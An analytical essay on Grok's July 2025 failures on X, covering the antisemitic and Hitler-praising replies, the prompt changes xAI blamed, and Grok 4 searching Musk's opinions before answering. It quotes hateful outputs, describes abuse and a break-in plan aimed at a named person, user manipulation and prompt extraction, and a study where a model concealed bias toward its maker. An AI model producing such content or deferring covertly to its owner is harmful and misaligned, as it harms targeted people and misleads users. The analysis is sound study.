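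If everything worked as written, the software passed the model any thread in which a user tagged the bot. The model then searched, opened the pages it found, decided whether they supported a claim and wrote its answer. The rules assigned none of this checking to a second model or a person, although xAI could have had safeguards that the prompt does not describe. On 8 July the company announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests that any earlier filter had been weak.

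In the @grok bot, the same process generated both a claim and the judgement that the claim was well supported. Newspapers separate the reporter from the editor because people are poor judges of their own evidence. The prompt's condition that claims be well supported was more text for the model to take into account, and no program tested whether the model had met it. If the model skipped the check or did it badly, the reply went out anyway.

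The format made this worse. Supporting a claim that one group dominates an industry requires a definition of dominance, a list of who holds the senior posts and a comparison with other industries. The bot answered almost instantly and had room for about 75 words, which was enough for the claim but not the evidence, so readers could not easily check it either. The ban on refusing users also removed a safe option. "I can't find support for that" is a helpful answer, but a model told never to refuse may treat it as a refusal.

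Other chatbots also check their own claims and make mistakes, but the @grok bot posted its mistakes publicly, and its prompt encouraged claims likely to offend.

### The posts of 8 July

The worst replies appeared on Tuesday, 8 July. They began with an X account under the name Cindy Steinberg, which had called the children who died at the Texas camp "future fascists". When someone showed the @grok bot a screenshot of a woman in a video, it identified her as Steinberg and wrote that she was "gleefully celebrating the tragic deaths of white kids". It added: "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say." "Every damn time" comes from an antisemitic meme that people post when someone they dislike has a Jewish name.

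The identification was wrong. NPR found what appears to be the same video on TikTok from as early as 2021, four years before the flood. The Daily Dot reported that the account was likely fake. The Post Millennial, citing Rolling Stone, reported that the profile photo belonged to a woman who said somebody had used it without her knowledge. Grok had apparently linked an old video to an unrelated account, then drawn a conclusion about Jews from a name that a troll had probably made up.

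When users asked what it meant, Grok said that people with surnames like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism, especially the anti-white variety", CBS News reported. When asked about the "pattern", it listed Jewish surnames, which it called a "starter pack", and added that "noticing isn't hating". Requests for evidence should have exposed the weakness of the claim, but Grok answered them with more anecdotes. A list of Jewish activists leaves out activists who are not Jewish and Jews who are not activists, so it cannot show a link between being Jewish and being an activist.

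Another user asked which 20th-century figure could best handle "this problem". Accounts differ on whether the problem meant Jews or the events around the flood, but the bot took it to be "vile anti-white hate" and answered "Adolf Hitler, no question." *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that when asked why Hitler would be effective, the bot described rounding people up, stripping their rights and using "camps and worse". The Hitler answer had about 50,000 views before xAI deleted it. In another reply, quoted in Peters's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, the bot said Hitler had "plenty" of solutions for America, including on immigration and the economy.

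The bot also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein. It wrote "Embracing my inner MechaHitler is the only way" in a reply that JNS quotes in *After posting support for Adolf Hitler, Musk takes Grok AI offline*. It later called the name "pure satire". It also told users that "Elon's recent tweaks just dialed down the woke filters". Many people shared this as a confession, but the bot could have picked up the explanation from Musk's announcement and the posts around it.

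In Poland, the bot called Prime Minister Donald Tusk "a fucking traitor" and made offensive remarks about his wife, Notes from Poland reported. According to Polskie Radio, the bot was answering provocative prompts, and it also accused Tusk of selling Poland to Germany and of demanding a recount after losing the 2025 presidential election. Tusk was not a candidate in that election, which his party's candidate lost. In Turkey, the bot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, according to *Grok's Meltdown* (Ticong, 2025).

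The most threatening replies were about Will Stancil, a Minnesota lawyer and former Democratic candidate for local office who often argues about politics on X. *Grok, Garcia, and Liability for Rogue AI* (2025) describes how the bot wrote detailed fantasies of raping him at the request of several users and gave one user a plan for breaking into his house. A gunman had killed a Minnesota lawmaker weeks earlier. The day after the replies, Stancil said he was considering a lawsuit, TheWrap reported in *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*.

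### Facts, values and abuse

These replies failed in different ways, and the published instruction is relevant to only some of them. The table includes the weekend's answer about Democrats because it is the clearest example of a political opinion.

| Reply | Kind of content | Could the published line have licensed it? |
|---|---|---|
| The woman in the video is Cindy Steinberg and is celebrating the deaths | False factual claim | No. The evidence pointed the other way. |
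| People with Jewish surnames keep turning up in "anti-white" activism | Factual claim without support, used to disparage Jews | Only if anecdotes count as substantiation, which the wording did not rule out |
| Tusk lost the presidential election and wants a recount | False factual claim | No |
| Electing more Democrats would be detrimental | Value judgement, with some disputed factual claims behind it | No, although the citation of a think tank may have passed for substantiation |
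| Hitler would be the best person to deal with the problem | Value judgement in favour of genocide | No. Evidence cannot substantiate it. |
| Tusk is "a fucking traitor" | Abuse | No |
| The fantasies and the break-in plan about Stancil | Abuse and incitement to a crime | No. They make no claim that could be true. |

Read literally, the instruction permitted almost none of these posts. The surname claim comes closest, because the instruction invites generalisations about ethnic groups that are presented as truths other people are too timid to state. Proper support for the claim would need figures on how many activists of the relevant kind are Jewish, and even a high number would not show that they were hostile to white people. The claim therefore fails a strict reading of "well substantiated", though under a loose reading a list of names would be enough.

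The answer about Democrats matters more for political reticence than the praise of Hitler does. Hardly anyone who finds other chatbots too cautious wants one that recommends death camps. But if a developer dropped reticence on value questions, its chatbot would routinely give ordinary partisan opinions like the one about Democrats, which millions of people share and millions reject.

The line may still have encouraged replies it did not permit, because a model might treat "politically incorrect" as a cue for a certain style and give little weight to the condition that follows. But the replies also broke the neighbouring rules. They were very informal, and the bot told one critic to "upgrade your worldview" despite the ban on berating users. Either the model was following its published prompt very loosely or something else was influencing it. xAI later blamed different instructions, which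 Willison (2025) reproduces.

### The rollback

At about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, the bot called its Hitler answer "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. This explanation was also doubtful, because the bot signed it "As Grok 3" and xAI did not release Grok 4, the next model, until the following day.

xAI's later statement, copied in *groks instructies*, puts the shutdown of the bot at about 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, which is 6:13 p.m. Eastern. For a while it answered with images alone, and then it stopped doing that as well. At about 7 p.m. the Grok account announced that xAI was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts". The company deleted many of them, though screenshots had already spread to other networks.

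xAI removed the politically-incorrect line after it had silenced the bot. The first version of *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise* noted that the line was still in the public prompt when the text replies had already ceased. By 9:50 p.m. it was gone. Stopping the bot first was sensible, since that works whatever the cause is. The removal suggests that somebody at xAI suspected the line, or at least thought it looked bad, but does not show that it was responsible.

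The edit was also very small. The copy in AI Central shows that xAI shortened a passage from seven lines to six. It kept the presumption that media viewpoints are biased and the rule against refusing users. xAI soon restored the line about political incorrectness, as The Verge reported in *Grok will no longer call itself Hitler*.

On Wednesday, 9 July, Musk offered an explanation, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This is true of much of what happened. Users asked for the fantasies about Stancil, Polish users provoked the insults to Tusk, and NPR reported that neo-Nazi accounts goaded the bot into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI had told Grok never to refuse a user, although the danger of such manipulation was well known. In 2016, users needed less than a day to bait Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on the same network, into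 praising Hitler.

Compliance explains less about the Steinberg exchange. Users asked the bot to interpret the surname remark after it had made the remark, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* also describes unprompted Nazi references. Compliance also doesn't explain why the bot kept attacking Steinberg after several users told it that it had identified the wrong woman. CBS News reported that it admitted the mistake more than once and then resumed the attacks, sometimes in the same conversation.

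## What caused the posts: xAI's explanation and the evidence

On the night of 11 to 12 July 2025, xAI apologised on Grok's X account and gave a much more technical explanation than Musk's remark about compliance. It said that old instructions had accidentally been added back to the @grok bot's input. This explanation fits the timing of the worst replies, which were posted on 8 July, but the replies about Jewish executives in Hollywood came earlier.

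### The code change of 7 July

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated part of the software that prepares the @grok bot's input. The update added "deprecated" instructions, meaning instructions that had been retired but not deleted. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model and affected none of its other Grok services.

The instructions stayed in place for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. Staff had noticed bad replies that morning, at least three hours before the shutdown.

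xAI listed the restored instructions in its thread, which *groks instructies* copies in full. It blamed three of them:

- The bot should "tell it like it is" and have no fear of offending "people who are politically correct".
- It should work out a post's "tone, context and language" and match them in its answer.
- It should write "just like a human" and hold the user's interest, without repeating what the post already contained.

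The others told the bot to be "maximally based", to mention any related news or world event, to avoid obvious reactions, to admit when it was guessing and to leave out links and citations. One repeated the May prompt's line about extreme scepticism.

According to xAI, the three lines sometimes led the bot to ignore its "core values" to make a reply engaging, and so to produce unethical or controversial opinions. xAI said they also led it to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech, because it prioritized matching earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing.

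xAI said it deleted the restored instructions, rebuilt the system around them and replayed the threads that had set off the bad replies to confirm the fix. It also added monitoring and checks before release. Under its normal procedure, xAI tests a new model by itself and then again inside the bot, where testers try to provoke it. The company did not say whether the update of 7 July went through those tests. Since the update changed only the code around the model, it may have skipped them.

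### What the ablations can show

xAI said it had found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers run the same threads through the bot many times with all the instructions in place and count the hateful replies. Then they remove one line and run the threads again. If the count drops sharply, the line contributed. They need many runs because a model's answers vary even when the input stays the same.

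This is the right kind of test, and only xAI could run it on the exact system. But the company published no numbers, so nobody outside knows how much each line mattered. It also didn't say whether it had tried removing the politically-incorrect line, which was in the public prompt throughout those 16 hours. If the hateful replies required both that line and the instruction to reflect a thread's tone, removing either one would have stopped them. A team that tested only the restored instructions would then blame the one about tone and miss the politically-incorrect line's role.

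xAI also had an interest in the result. An old instruction that returns by accident is a bug, whereas the politically-incorrect line was a deliberate choice that the company soon made again. This does not show that xAI misreported its tests, but it is a good reason to want the figures.

The word "deprecated" also suggests that the instructions had been used before. If they had once run in the public bot, they apparently caused no outbreak like this one, so something newer, such as the July prompt or a change to the model, must have combined with them. xAI did not say when it had used the instructions or whether it had ever used all of them together.

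### From a hostile thread to a hostile reply

A language model is likely to continue a thread full of insults with another insult, because that is how such threads usually go in its training text. Developers counteract this by training the model to answer as an assistant whose manner stays much the same whoever it is talking to. The restored lines worked against that training, since a bot told to reply "just like a human" and reflect the tone of the post will tend to write what another participant in the quarrel would.

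The instruction not to repeat information probably made this worse. If a user calls a politician a crook and tags the bot, an assistant would say what the politician has been accused of and what came of it. A bot that must match the tone, avoid the obvious and add something new can do all three most easily with a stronger insult. Its reply then becomes part of the thread, and the software passes it back to the model with the next question, so the next answer has to match a more hostile text. That could be why the bot kept returning to its attacks on "Cindy Steinberg" after it had admitted its mistake.

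xAI's explanation also accounts for the way the replies broke the public prompt's rules on formality and berating users. The politically-incorrect line gives no reason for that, but an order to sound human and match the thread does.

Mirroring cannot be the whole cause, though, because some of the Nazi references came without prompting, as Engadget noted. A thread can also be hostile without mentioning Jews, so the model must have got "every damn time" from somewhere else. thezvi's *No, Grok, No* quotes the writer Byrne Hobart, who suggested that it came from text that remarks on surnames. People rarely write that an author's surname makes no difference to them, so much of that text comes from people who think surnames matter. A model that has to say something beyond the obvious about a Jewish name would draw on it.

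### The Hollywood replies came first

Grok's reply about Jewish executives was public at least 27 hours before the code change, so the restored instructions cannot have caused it. The bot's first reply in the Hollywood thread is dated 6 July in the copy MobileSyrup embedded. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* reports that the technology site Gizmodo covered the bot's strange behaviour that same Sunday. Amin's (2025) *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok*, which has "Jewish Execs" in its headline, was published at 8:26 a.m. Indian time on 7 July, which is 7:56 p.m. Pacific time on the 6th. xAI did not mention the reply about Jewish executives in its explanation.

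The thread nevertheless fits the pattern xAI described. It began with a post saying that films become almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". A user asked the bot "once I know what?", and the bot brought up anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. Another user asked whether "a particular group" ran Hollywood and put these themes into its films, and the bot named Jewish executives. So the bot was already going along with users on a conspiracy theory before the instruction to reflect their tone came back.

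The question was leading, but according to eWeek the bot was still rejecting such claims in June, so something changed between then and 6 July.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, attributed the bot's move to the right to the new system prompt, which Hansen dated to Monday, 7 July. The bot's answers about Hollywood and about electing Democrats were already public by then, so his explanation can cover them only if the bot was running on the new prompt before xAI published it, which is quite possible. One user whom thezvi quotes noticed at the time that the public prompts had not changed, and guessed that the material the bot was retrieving was the cause. A new version of the model could also explain the answers, since Musk had announced unspecified improvements on 4 July.

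### Whether the politically-incorrect line was enough

The public record allows a rough before-and-after comparison. All times are Pacific.

| Period | Politically-incorrect line | Restored instructions | What the bot posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July to 4 p.m. on 6 July | Unknown, since xAI had not published it | No | Partisan answers and the Hollywood replies |
| 4 p.m. on 6 July to 11 p.m. on 7 July | Yes | No | Nothing reported as extreme as the next day's posts |
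| 11 p.m. on 7 July to 3:13 p.m. on 8 July | Yes | Yes | The Steinberg replies, praise of Hitler, "MechaHitler" |
| From 15 July | Yes | No, according to xAI | No second outbreak reported that month |

The second row is evidence against the idea that the line alone produced the praise of Hitler. The line was in the public prompt for about 31 hours before the code change, and the worst posts all date from the day after the change. But 31 hours is a short time to judge by, and far more people were trying to provoke the bot on Tuesday, when its replies were spreading across X.

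The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that xAI put the line back into the bot's prompt on 15 July, and its chronology records no second outbreak afterwards. By then, xAI had deleted the restored instructions, said it had begun to block hate speech before the bot posted, added monitoring and, on 11 July, given the bot another new prompt. Any of these changes could have prevented a repeat even if the line had contributed to the first outbreak.

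Grok 4 provides a second comparison. xAI released it on 9 July, the day after removing the line from the bot's prompt. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found the same permission in the new model's instructions. A copy that the user pre63 posted on GitHub has it in its original form, with "well substantiated" as the only condition. As far as reports from that week show, Grok 4 did not praise Hitler in response to ordinary questions. But people used it mostly in private chats, with no angry thread in the input and no audience to entertain.

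xAI then tightened Grok 4's instructions. The version of 13 July asked for empirical evidence rather than anecdotes. *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* also shows a new rule for subjective political questions in which the user demands a partisan answer or a particular format. The model could ignore such demands and look for a "non-partisan viewpoint". This protected it against leading questions like the one about Hollywood, and it also moved Grok back towards the reticence that other developers practise. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* confirms that the politically-incorrect line stayed in Grok 4's published prompt after these changes.

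The sentence xAI blamed and the one it kept both tell the model not to worry about political correctness. But the one it kept, which is in the published prompt, is about claims and requires support for them. The restored sentence that xAI blamed tells the bot not to fear offending people and sets no condition, so a model can satisfy it with an insult. The restored instructions also told the bot to leave out links and citations, so a reader could not check whether a claim was well substantiated.

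If xAI's ablations were sound, they are evidence that an instruction not to fear giving offence can do serious damage in a public thread. They don't show whether the published line about politically incorrect claims would do the same, or whether the instruction about offence would have been harmful without the two about tone and engagement. The restored instructions were probably necessary for the posts of 8 July, and the politically incorrect line may have made them worse.

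### Retrieved posts and provocation

The bot's input also included search results, and the early July edit seems to have made it more likely to trust them. thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls, an X user who compared versions of the prompt and pointed out that a larger change two days before the outbreak had removed lines telling the bot to be cautious about X posts and web results. The May prompt had included a reminder that such results "are NOT your beliefs". Without such a warning, a model could more easily take a dozen posts with the same complaint as evidence. The bot's habit of writing that critics "substantiate" a claim is consistent with this.

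A smaller incident shows that retrieval can produce an offensive answer without a hostile user or a hateful instruction. In mid-July, users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's posts and answered "MechaHitler". xAI then instructed the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. Willison (2025) records that xAI later added the words "even when asked". The same thing may have happened on 8 July, when posts about the bot's earlier replies were widespread on X, but xAI has not published what the bot retrieved that day.

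Provocation by users also mattered, since the bot normally writes only when someone tags it. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) reports that the bot repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. That rate suggests that many people were prompting it, and also that the trope was very easy to elicit, which points more to a fault in the bot than to clever manipulation.

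Some threads may have been more contrived than they appear. thezvi warns that a message to Grok can contain instructions that human readers can't see, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received. Hidden instructions could explain a few of the strangest replies, but probably not a pattern across so many threads.

PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* quotes a later post in which Musk blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate the bot. A regression is a change that brings back an old fault or breaks something that used to work. His explanation agrees with xAI's and, unlike his first remark, gives a reason why manipulation had become so easy. Users had been trying to get outrageous replies out of Grok for months.

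### Training

On 12 July, Musk also blamed the model. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces a post in which he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that "too much garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level". The foundation model is the large model that exists before a developer adds prompts and product features. Musk's account and xAI's claim that the cause was independent of the model could both be right, though they seem to conflict. xAI was describing what had changed on the night of 7 July, while Musk was describing why Grok was hard to steer away from both "woke" answers and "mechahitler". A model with different training might have been rude, but no worse, under the same instructions.

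Before xAI published its explanation, thezvi thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause. He was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to the prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have produced anything similar. He also raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects. In the experiment that gave the phenomenon its name, researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, including praise of Nazis. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained Grok on deliberately offensive answers, but if it did, the training might have had similarly broad effects.

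The main evidence that training alone did not cause the posts is that the Grok assistant seemed unaffected. xAI said the problem was confined to the bot, and the reports thezvi had seen by then were consistent with that. If the assistant and the bot shared a model, its training cannot explain why they behaved so differently on the same day. This argument has gaps, since the bot may have run on its own version of the model and bad answers in private chats are less likely to become public. But the posts' sudden start on 8 July also suggests a change in the bot's input.

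Training could still have determined what the bot said once its instructions had gone wrong. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which contain many conspiracy theories. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up*, the journalist Max Read wrote that a badly worded prompt and new or altered training data had probably both contributed. He added that Grok might also have been imitating Musk.

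### The published prompt and the one in use

On 8 July, the prompts on xAI's GitHub page included the "politically incorrect" line but not the sentence about offending people. Willison (2025) found, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that this second sentence appears nowhere in the history of the published prompts. Many commentators blamed the published line for the posts, which was reasonable on the evidence they had. But if xAI is right, they blamed the wrong sentence because the company had not published the one responsible.

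This was two months after xAI promised to publish its prompts. Willison recommended that the GitHub page update automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt, which would prevent delays and forgotten edits. Automatic updates might not have revealed the fault of 7 July, because other software added the old instructions before the text reached the model, and the prompt file itself could have stayed the same. To reveal such a fault, xAI would have to publish the complete text that the model receives or let an outside auditor inspect it. For a bot that answers public posts, publishing most of that text would raise few privacy problems.

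Asking the chatbot for its instructions is an unreliable way to learn them. One user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a version that cost $300 a month, for its system prompt and received a reply that it was unable to show the prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, then added that it might be a display bug. Another user extracted a prompt, but Heavy could have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated it.

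No published experiment seems to have tested xAI's explanation independently. The closest is a New York Times analysis, described by The Decoder, in which reporters gave Grok its historical system prompts through the API and asked it 41 political questions. The analysis measured how the prompts changed Grok's political answers, but not whether the restored instructions made the bot hateful in a hostile thread.

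Such a test would be fairly simple, because xAI has published the wording of both sets of instructions. Researchers could give the same model the same threads with the politically-incorrect line, with the restored instructions, with both and with neither. They could include calm threads as well as hostile ones to see how much of the hostility came from users. They could also repeat the test on other companies' models to check thezvi's prediction. The result would still be approximate, because the exact model may no longer be available, the bot's search results from that day are not public, and xAI's quotations of the restored lines differ slightly from its list of them.

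## Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release on 9 July 2025, users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before giving its own. Grok 4 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, known as a reasoning trace, before it answers. Users could see the searches by expanding this trace in the Grok assistant.

### The one-word question

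Willison heard about the behaviour from Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and AI researcher, and took out a subscription to check it. In the test that Willison (2025) describes in *Grok*, he typed "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." He got the result on his first attempt, and the trace went like this:

1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help because the topic was controversial.
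2. It searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict".
3. It searched X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
4. It wrote that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was checking whether his views would "guide the answer".
5. It answered "Israel".

The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Willison's question did not mention Musk, and a user who did not open the trace would have seen only the one-word answer. The word limit made a reticent answer difficult because it left no room to set out both sides of the war, but Grok could have answered "Neither".

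Howard had asked almost the same question. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that 54 of the 64 citations in his result concerned Musk's views. This count covers the citations for a single answer, so it doesn't show how often Grok searched for his views.

The technology site TechCrunch then tried other subjects and, according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, found that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration. When asked about Israel and Palestine, Grok first wrote that it would stay neutral because the issue was sensitive, but then searched for his views. The news agency AFP reported more cases in *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. The table shows how much the behaviour varied with the question.

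| Question | What Grok looked up | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Its stance on US immigration | Musk's views | A reply with a whole section on its "alignment with xAI Founder's views" |
| Whom it supports for mayor of New York | Polls, then Musk's posts | Musk's latest posts did not mention the race, but Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision" |
| Should we colonise Mars? | Musk's latest posts | Musk's opinion, as the main response |
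| The best type of mango | Nothing by Musk | An answer with no reference to him |

For the mayoral question, unlike the others, Grok had no opinion from Musk to repeat, so it estimated what he would think from his general outlook.

An X user also pointed out that asking "who should one support" instead of "who do you support" could produce a very different result. When Willison tried the new wording, Grok ignored the one-word limit, ran three web searches and two searches of X, and wrote a long reply with a table of arguments for each side. The table also had a column headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", whose entries mostly favoured Israel. One stated that Palestinian leaders had perpetuated the conflict by rejecting partition. Grok still gave a verdict, though the new wording gave users more arguments and sources to check.

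The behaviour was easy to reproduce on a few contentious questions, but nobody published a rate for it, so its frequency in ordinary use is unknown. People are also more likely to post a trace that names Musk than one that doesn't. AFP found that Grok cited Musk for only certain questions and left him out of most answers. Even the original question did not always trigger a search for him. Willison mentions a user whose Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

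### What the visible reasoning can prove

The searches are the strongest evidence because Grok's software ran them, and the model had the results as input when it wrote its answer. The model generates the sentences around the searches like any other text, so they are weaker evidence and may not describe what determined the answer.

Grok might have answered "Israel" without Musk's posts, so the trace does not prove that they changed the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine openly available models on seven reasoning benchmarks and found that they had often settled on an answer before the trace reached it, and then kept writing. Grok does not appear to have been among them, but the same thing could have happened in Willison's test.

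A controlled experiment would show whether Musk's opinion determines Grok 4's answers. Testers could ask the same question many times with the search results unaltered, with Musk's posts removed, and with invented posts in which he takes the opposite side. If the answers changed to match the invented posts, Musk's opinion would be the cause. The July tests did not include such an experiment.

A reasoning trace that didn't mention Musk would prove even less about what shaped Grok's answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer into the prompt, and models often followed it without mentioning it in their reasoning. So even if Grok's reasoning on a question about abortion doesn't mention Musk, his views may still have shaped the answer through training.

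Asking the model is not much use either. When AFP asked Grok whether it had instructions to consult Musk, it replied that this was "not a default or mandated step". That matched the prompt that users could see, but a model cannot reliably report how its developer trained it.

### Why Grok looked for Musk's view

Willison doubted that Grok had a hidden instruction to consult Musk, although that would be the simplest explanation. He asked Grok for its system prompt and posted the reply on GitHub under the name simonw (2025). The reply opens with "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" and contains no mention of Musk. Its instruction for controversial questions is to find sources that represent all sides, which is nearly the opposite of searching one man's posts. Willison also got Grok to print the instructions for its search tool and found no mention of Musk there.

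This is decent evidence but not proof. Days earlier, the @grok bot had received instructions that were not in xAI's published prompts. A commenter on Willison's GitHub page also thought the copy was incomplete because it lacked the specifications for Grok's tools.

Willison guessed that the model had enough information to make the connection to Musk by itself. The prompt identifies xAI as the model's maker, and the training text would have included the fact that Musk owns xAI. A model that has to give an opinion, but reasons that it has none, may then look for the opinion of the person in charge.

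Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested a slightly different mechanism. In The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, Ringer says that Grok probably took "you" to mean xAI's leadership. On this account, the model was answering a question about its makers' position. heise online's *Controversial topics* also linked the behaviour to questions that addressed Grok personally. But "Should we colonize Mars?" contains no "you", so Ringer's account cannot cover every case. A search for Musk's views would be reasonable there, though, because he runs a rocket company that aims to settle Mars.

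On 15 July, xAI confirmed something close to Willison's guess. It said that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, knowing that it was xAI's model, searched for what the company or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". xAI can inspect far more traces than outsiders can, so its account deserves some weight, but it published no data and did not explain why the model inferred that it should align with the company. Tim Kellogg, an AI architect at the software company Icertis, said in an Associated Press report reprinted in The Journal that the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok", unlike earlier oddities that came from prompt changes.

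Experiments on other models support one part of this explanation, namely that telling a model who made it can change its preferences. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji gave models a list of good and bad words and had them write one of two names beside each. A score of 0.5 meant no preference. Through the API, without a system prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.51 for "GPT" over "Claude". Adding one line stating that it was ChatGPT raised the score to 0.91, while falsely telling it that it was Claude lowered the score almost to zero.

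The preference extended to companies and, less strongly, to their chief executives. GPT-4o associated good words more with Sam Altman of OpenAI than with Dario Amodei of Anthropic even when it had a rival's identity (0.67), but the score was higher when it had its own (0.80). Lehr and colleagues did not report results for Grok, and matching names with words is very different from adopting someone's position on Gaza. Still, a line such as "You are Grok 4 built by xAI" can evidently affect more than a model's answers to questions about subscriptions.

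ChatGPT's prompt also appears to name its maker, so a prompt that does this can't by itself explain why Grok became known for searching for Musk's opinions. Grok's ability to search X directly probably contributed, because Musk posts there constantly about politics and a search for his opinion usually finds one. Grok's prompt probably contributed too, since it told the model to presume that subjective views in the media were biased but did not yet extend that presumption to X users.

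### The instruction to think independently

xAI first responded on 13 July. According to The Decoder, it added a comment to Grok's prompt which said that forming preferences from the public statements of its developers, and Musk in particular, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The comment also said that a fix to the underlying model was on its way. This suggests that xAI, too, thought that the prompt was not the whole cause.

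Two days later xAI added a firmer instruction that Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". If a user asked about such preferences, the model should "provide your own reasoned perspective".

xAI announced this together with its fix for the surname problem, in which Grok had searched for its last name and come back with "MechaHitler". In both cases, users asked the model about itself, it found no answer in its instructions, and it went looking for one. The surname fix told Grok to "trust your own knowledge and values". That works well for a surname, because the correct answer is that Grok doesn't have one.

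"Independent analysis" has a clear meaning for empirical questions but is harder to apply to opinions. If a user asks whether immigration lowers wages, Grok should go by the research, and Musk's posts are not evidence about wages. If the user asks whether a country should admit more immigrants, analysis can estimate the likely effects and expose contradictions in an argument, but it can't settle how much a migrant's gain should count against a citizen's loss. The instruction doesn't specify these weights, so Grok must get them from its training, the rest of its prompt, the sources it retrieves or the way the user phrases the question. xAI controls the first two.

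If training had already moved Grok towards Musk's views, the instruction would therefore stop the searches without changing the answers, and users would lose the only visible sign of where those answers came from.

xAI could reply that everyone gets their values from somewhere. A woman who opposes war because she grew up in a Quaker family still holds that opinion herself. This is a fair point, and a model that reaches the same verdict under many phrasings, and can defend it against objections, has a better claim to an opinion of its own than one that copies a post. But the woman's parents cannot rewrite her convictions overnight when she contradicts them in public. xAI can do this to Grok, and it edited the prompt more than once in 2025 after Musk complained about an answer.

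The instruction still had some value because, if Grok followed it, its answers would no longer change as soon as Musk changed his mind. Researchers could also test whether Grok's underlying tendencies had changed by turning search off and asking about many issues, including some on which Musk disagrees with most American conservatives. If Grok kept agreeing with him on those issues, training would be the likely reason.

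xAI also had a simpler option. The trace in Willison's test already contained the start of a reticent answer, when Grok noted that it had no personal opinions. xAI could have instructed the model to say so and then set out the arguments. It asked for a "reasoned perspective" instead, so the model still had to find one.

### Whose opinion a chatbot gives

The episode suggests a general argument for political reticence. Evidence cannot settle a value question, so a chatbot that answers one must get part of its answer from elsewhere. The developer controls most of the other sources, and the owner can direct the developer. An owner with strong political views is therefore a likely source of the chatbot's opinions, even if no one intends it.

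The argument establishes only a likelihood, because Musk's ownership of xAI did not guarantee that Grok would agree with him. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 Grok was telling users that Musk was not a good person, citing the spread of misinformation and labour practices at his companies. But the February 2025 instruction that shielded Musk and Trump from unfavourable sources showed that someone at xAI was willing to tilt the answers in Musk's favour.

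There is also broader evidence that companies influence the opinions their models express. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had a range of models describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations and compared the moral judgements in their answers. The judgements differed between models from different regions, and American models differed from one another on progressive values. This is a correlation, though, and a model can reflect the culture around a company without reflecting its owner's opinions.

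The main reply is that reticent chatbots also reflect their makers' values. The writer DiResta said the outputs of both Grok and Google's Gemini reflect the "values, incentives, and editorial judgments" of their creators.

Two studies from 2026 support the reply with evidence about how models treat the companies that made them, a narrower subject than politics. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had a user mention a possible investment and ask how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic, its maker, than when it was in OpenAI, and mostly did not disclose the influence. OpenAI's models showed no such bias on this question. The forecast is an empirical matter, so a rule against volunteering political opinions would not have prevented the bias.

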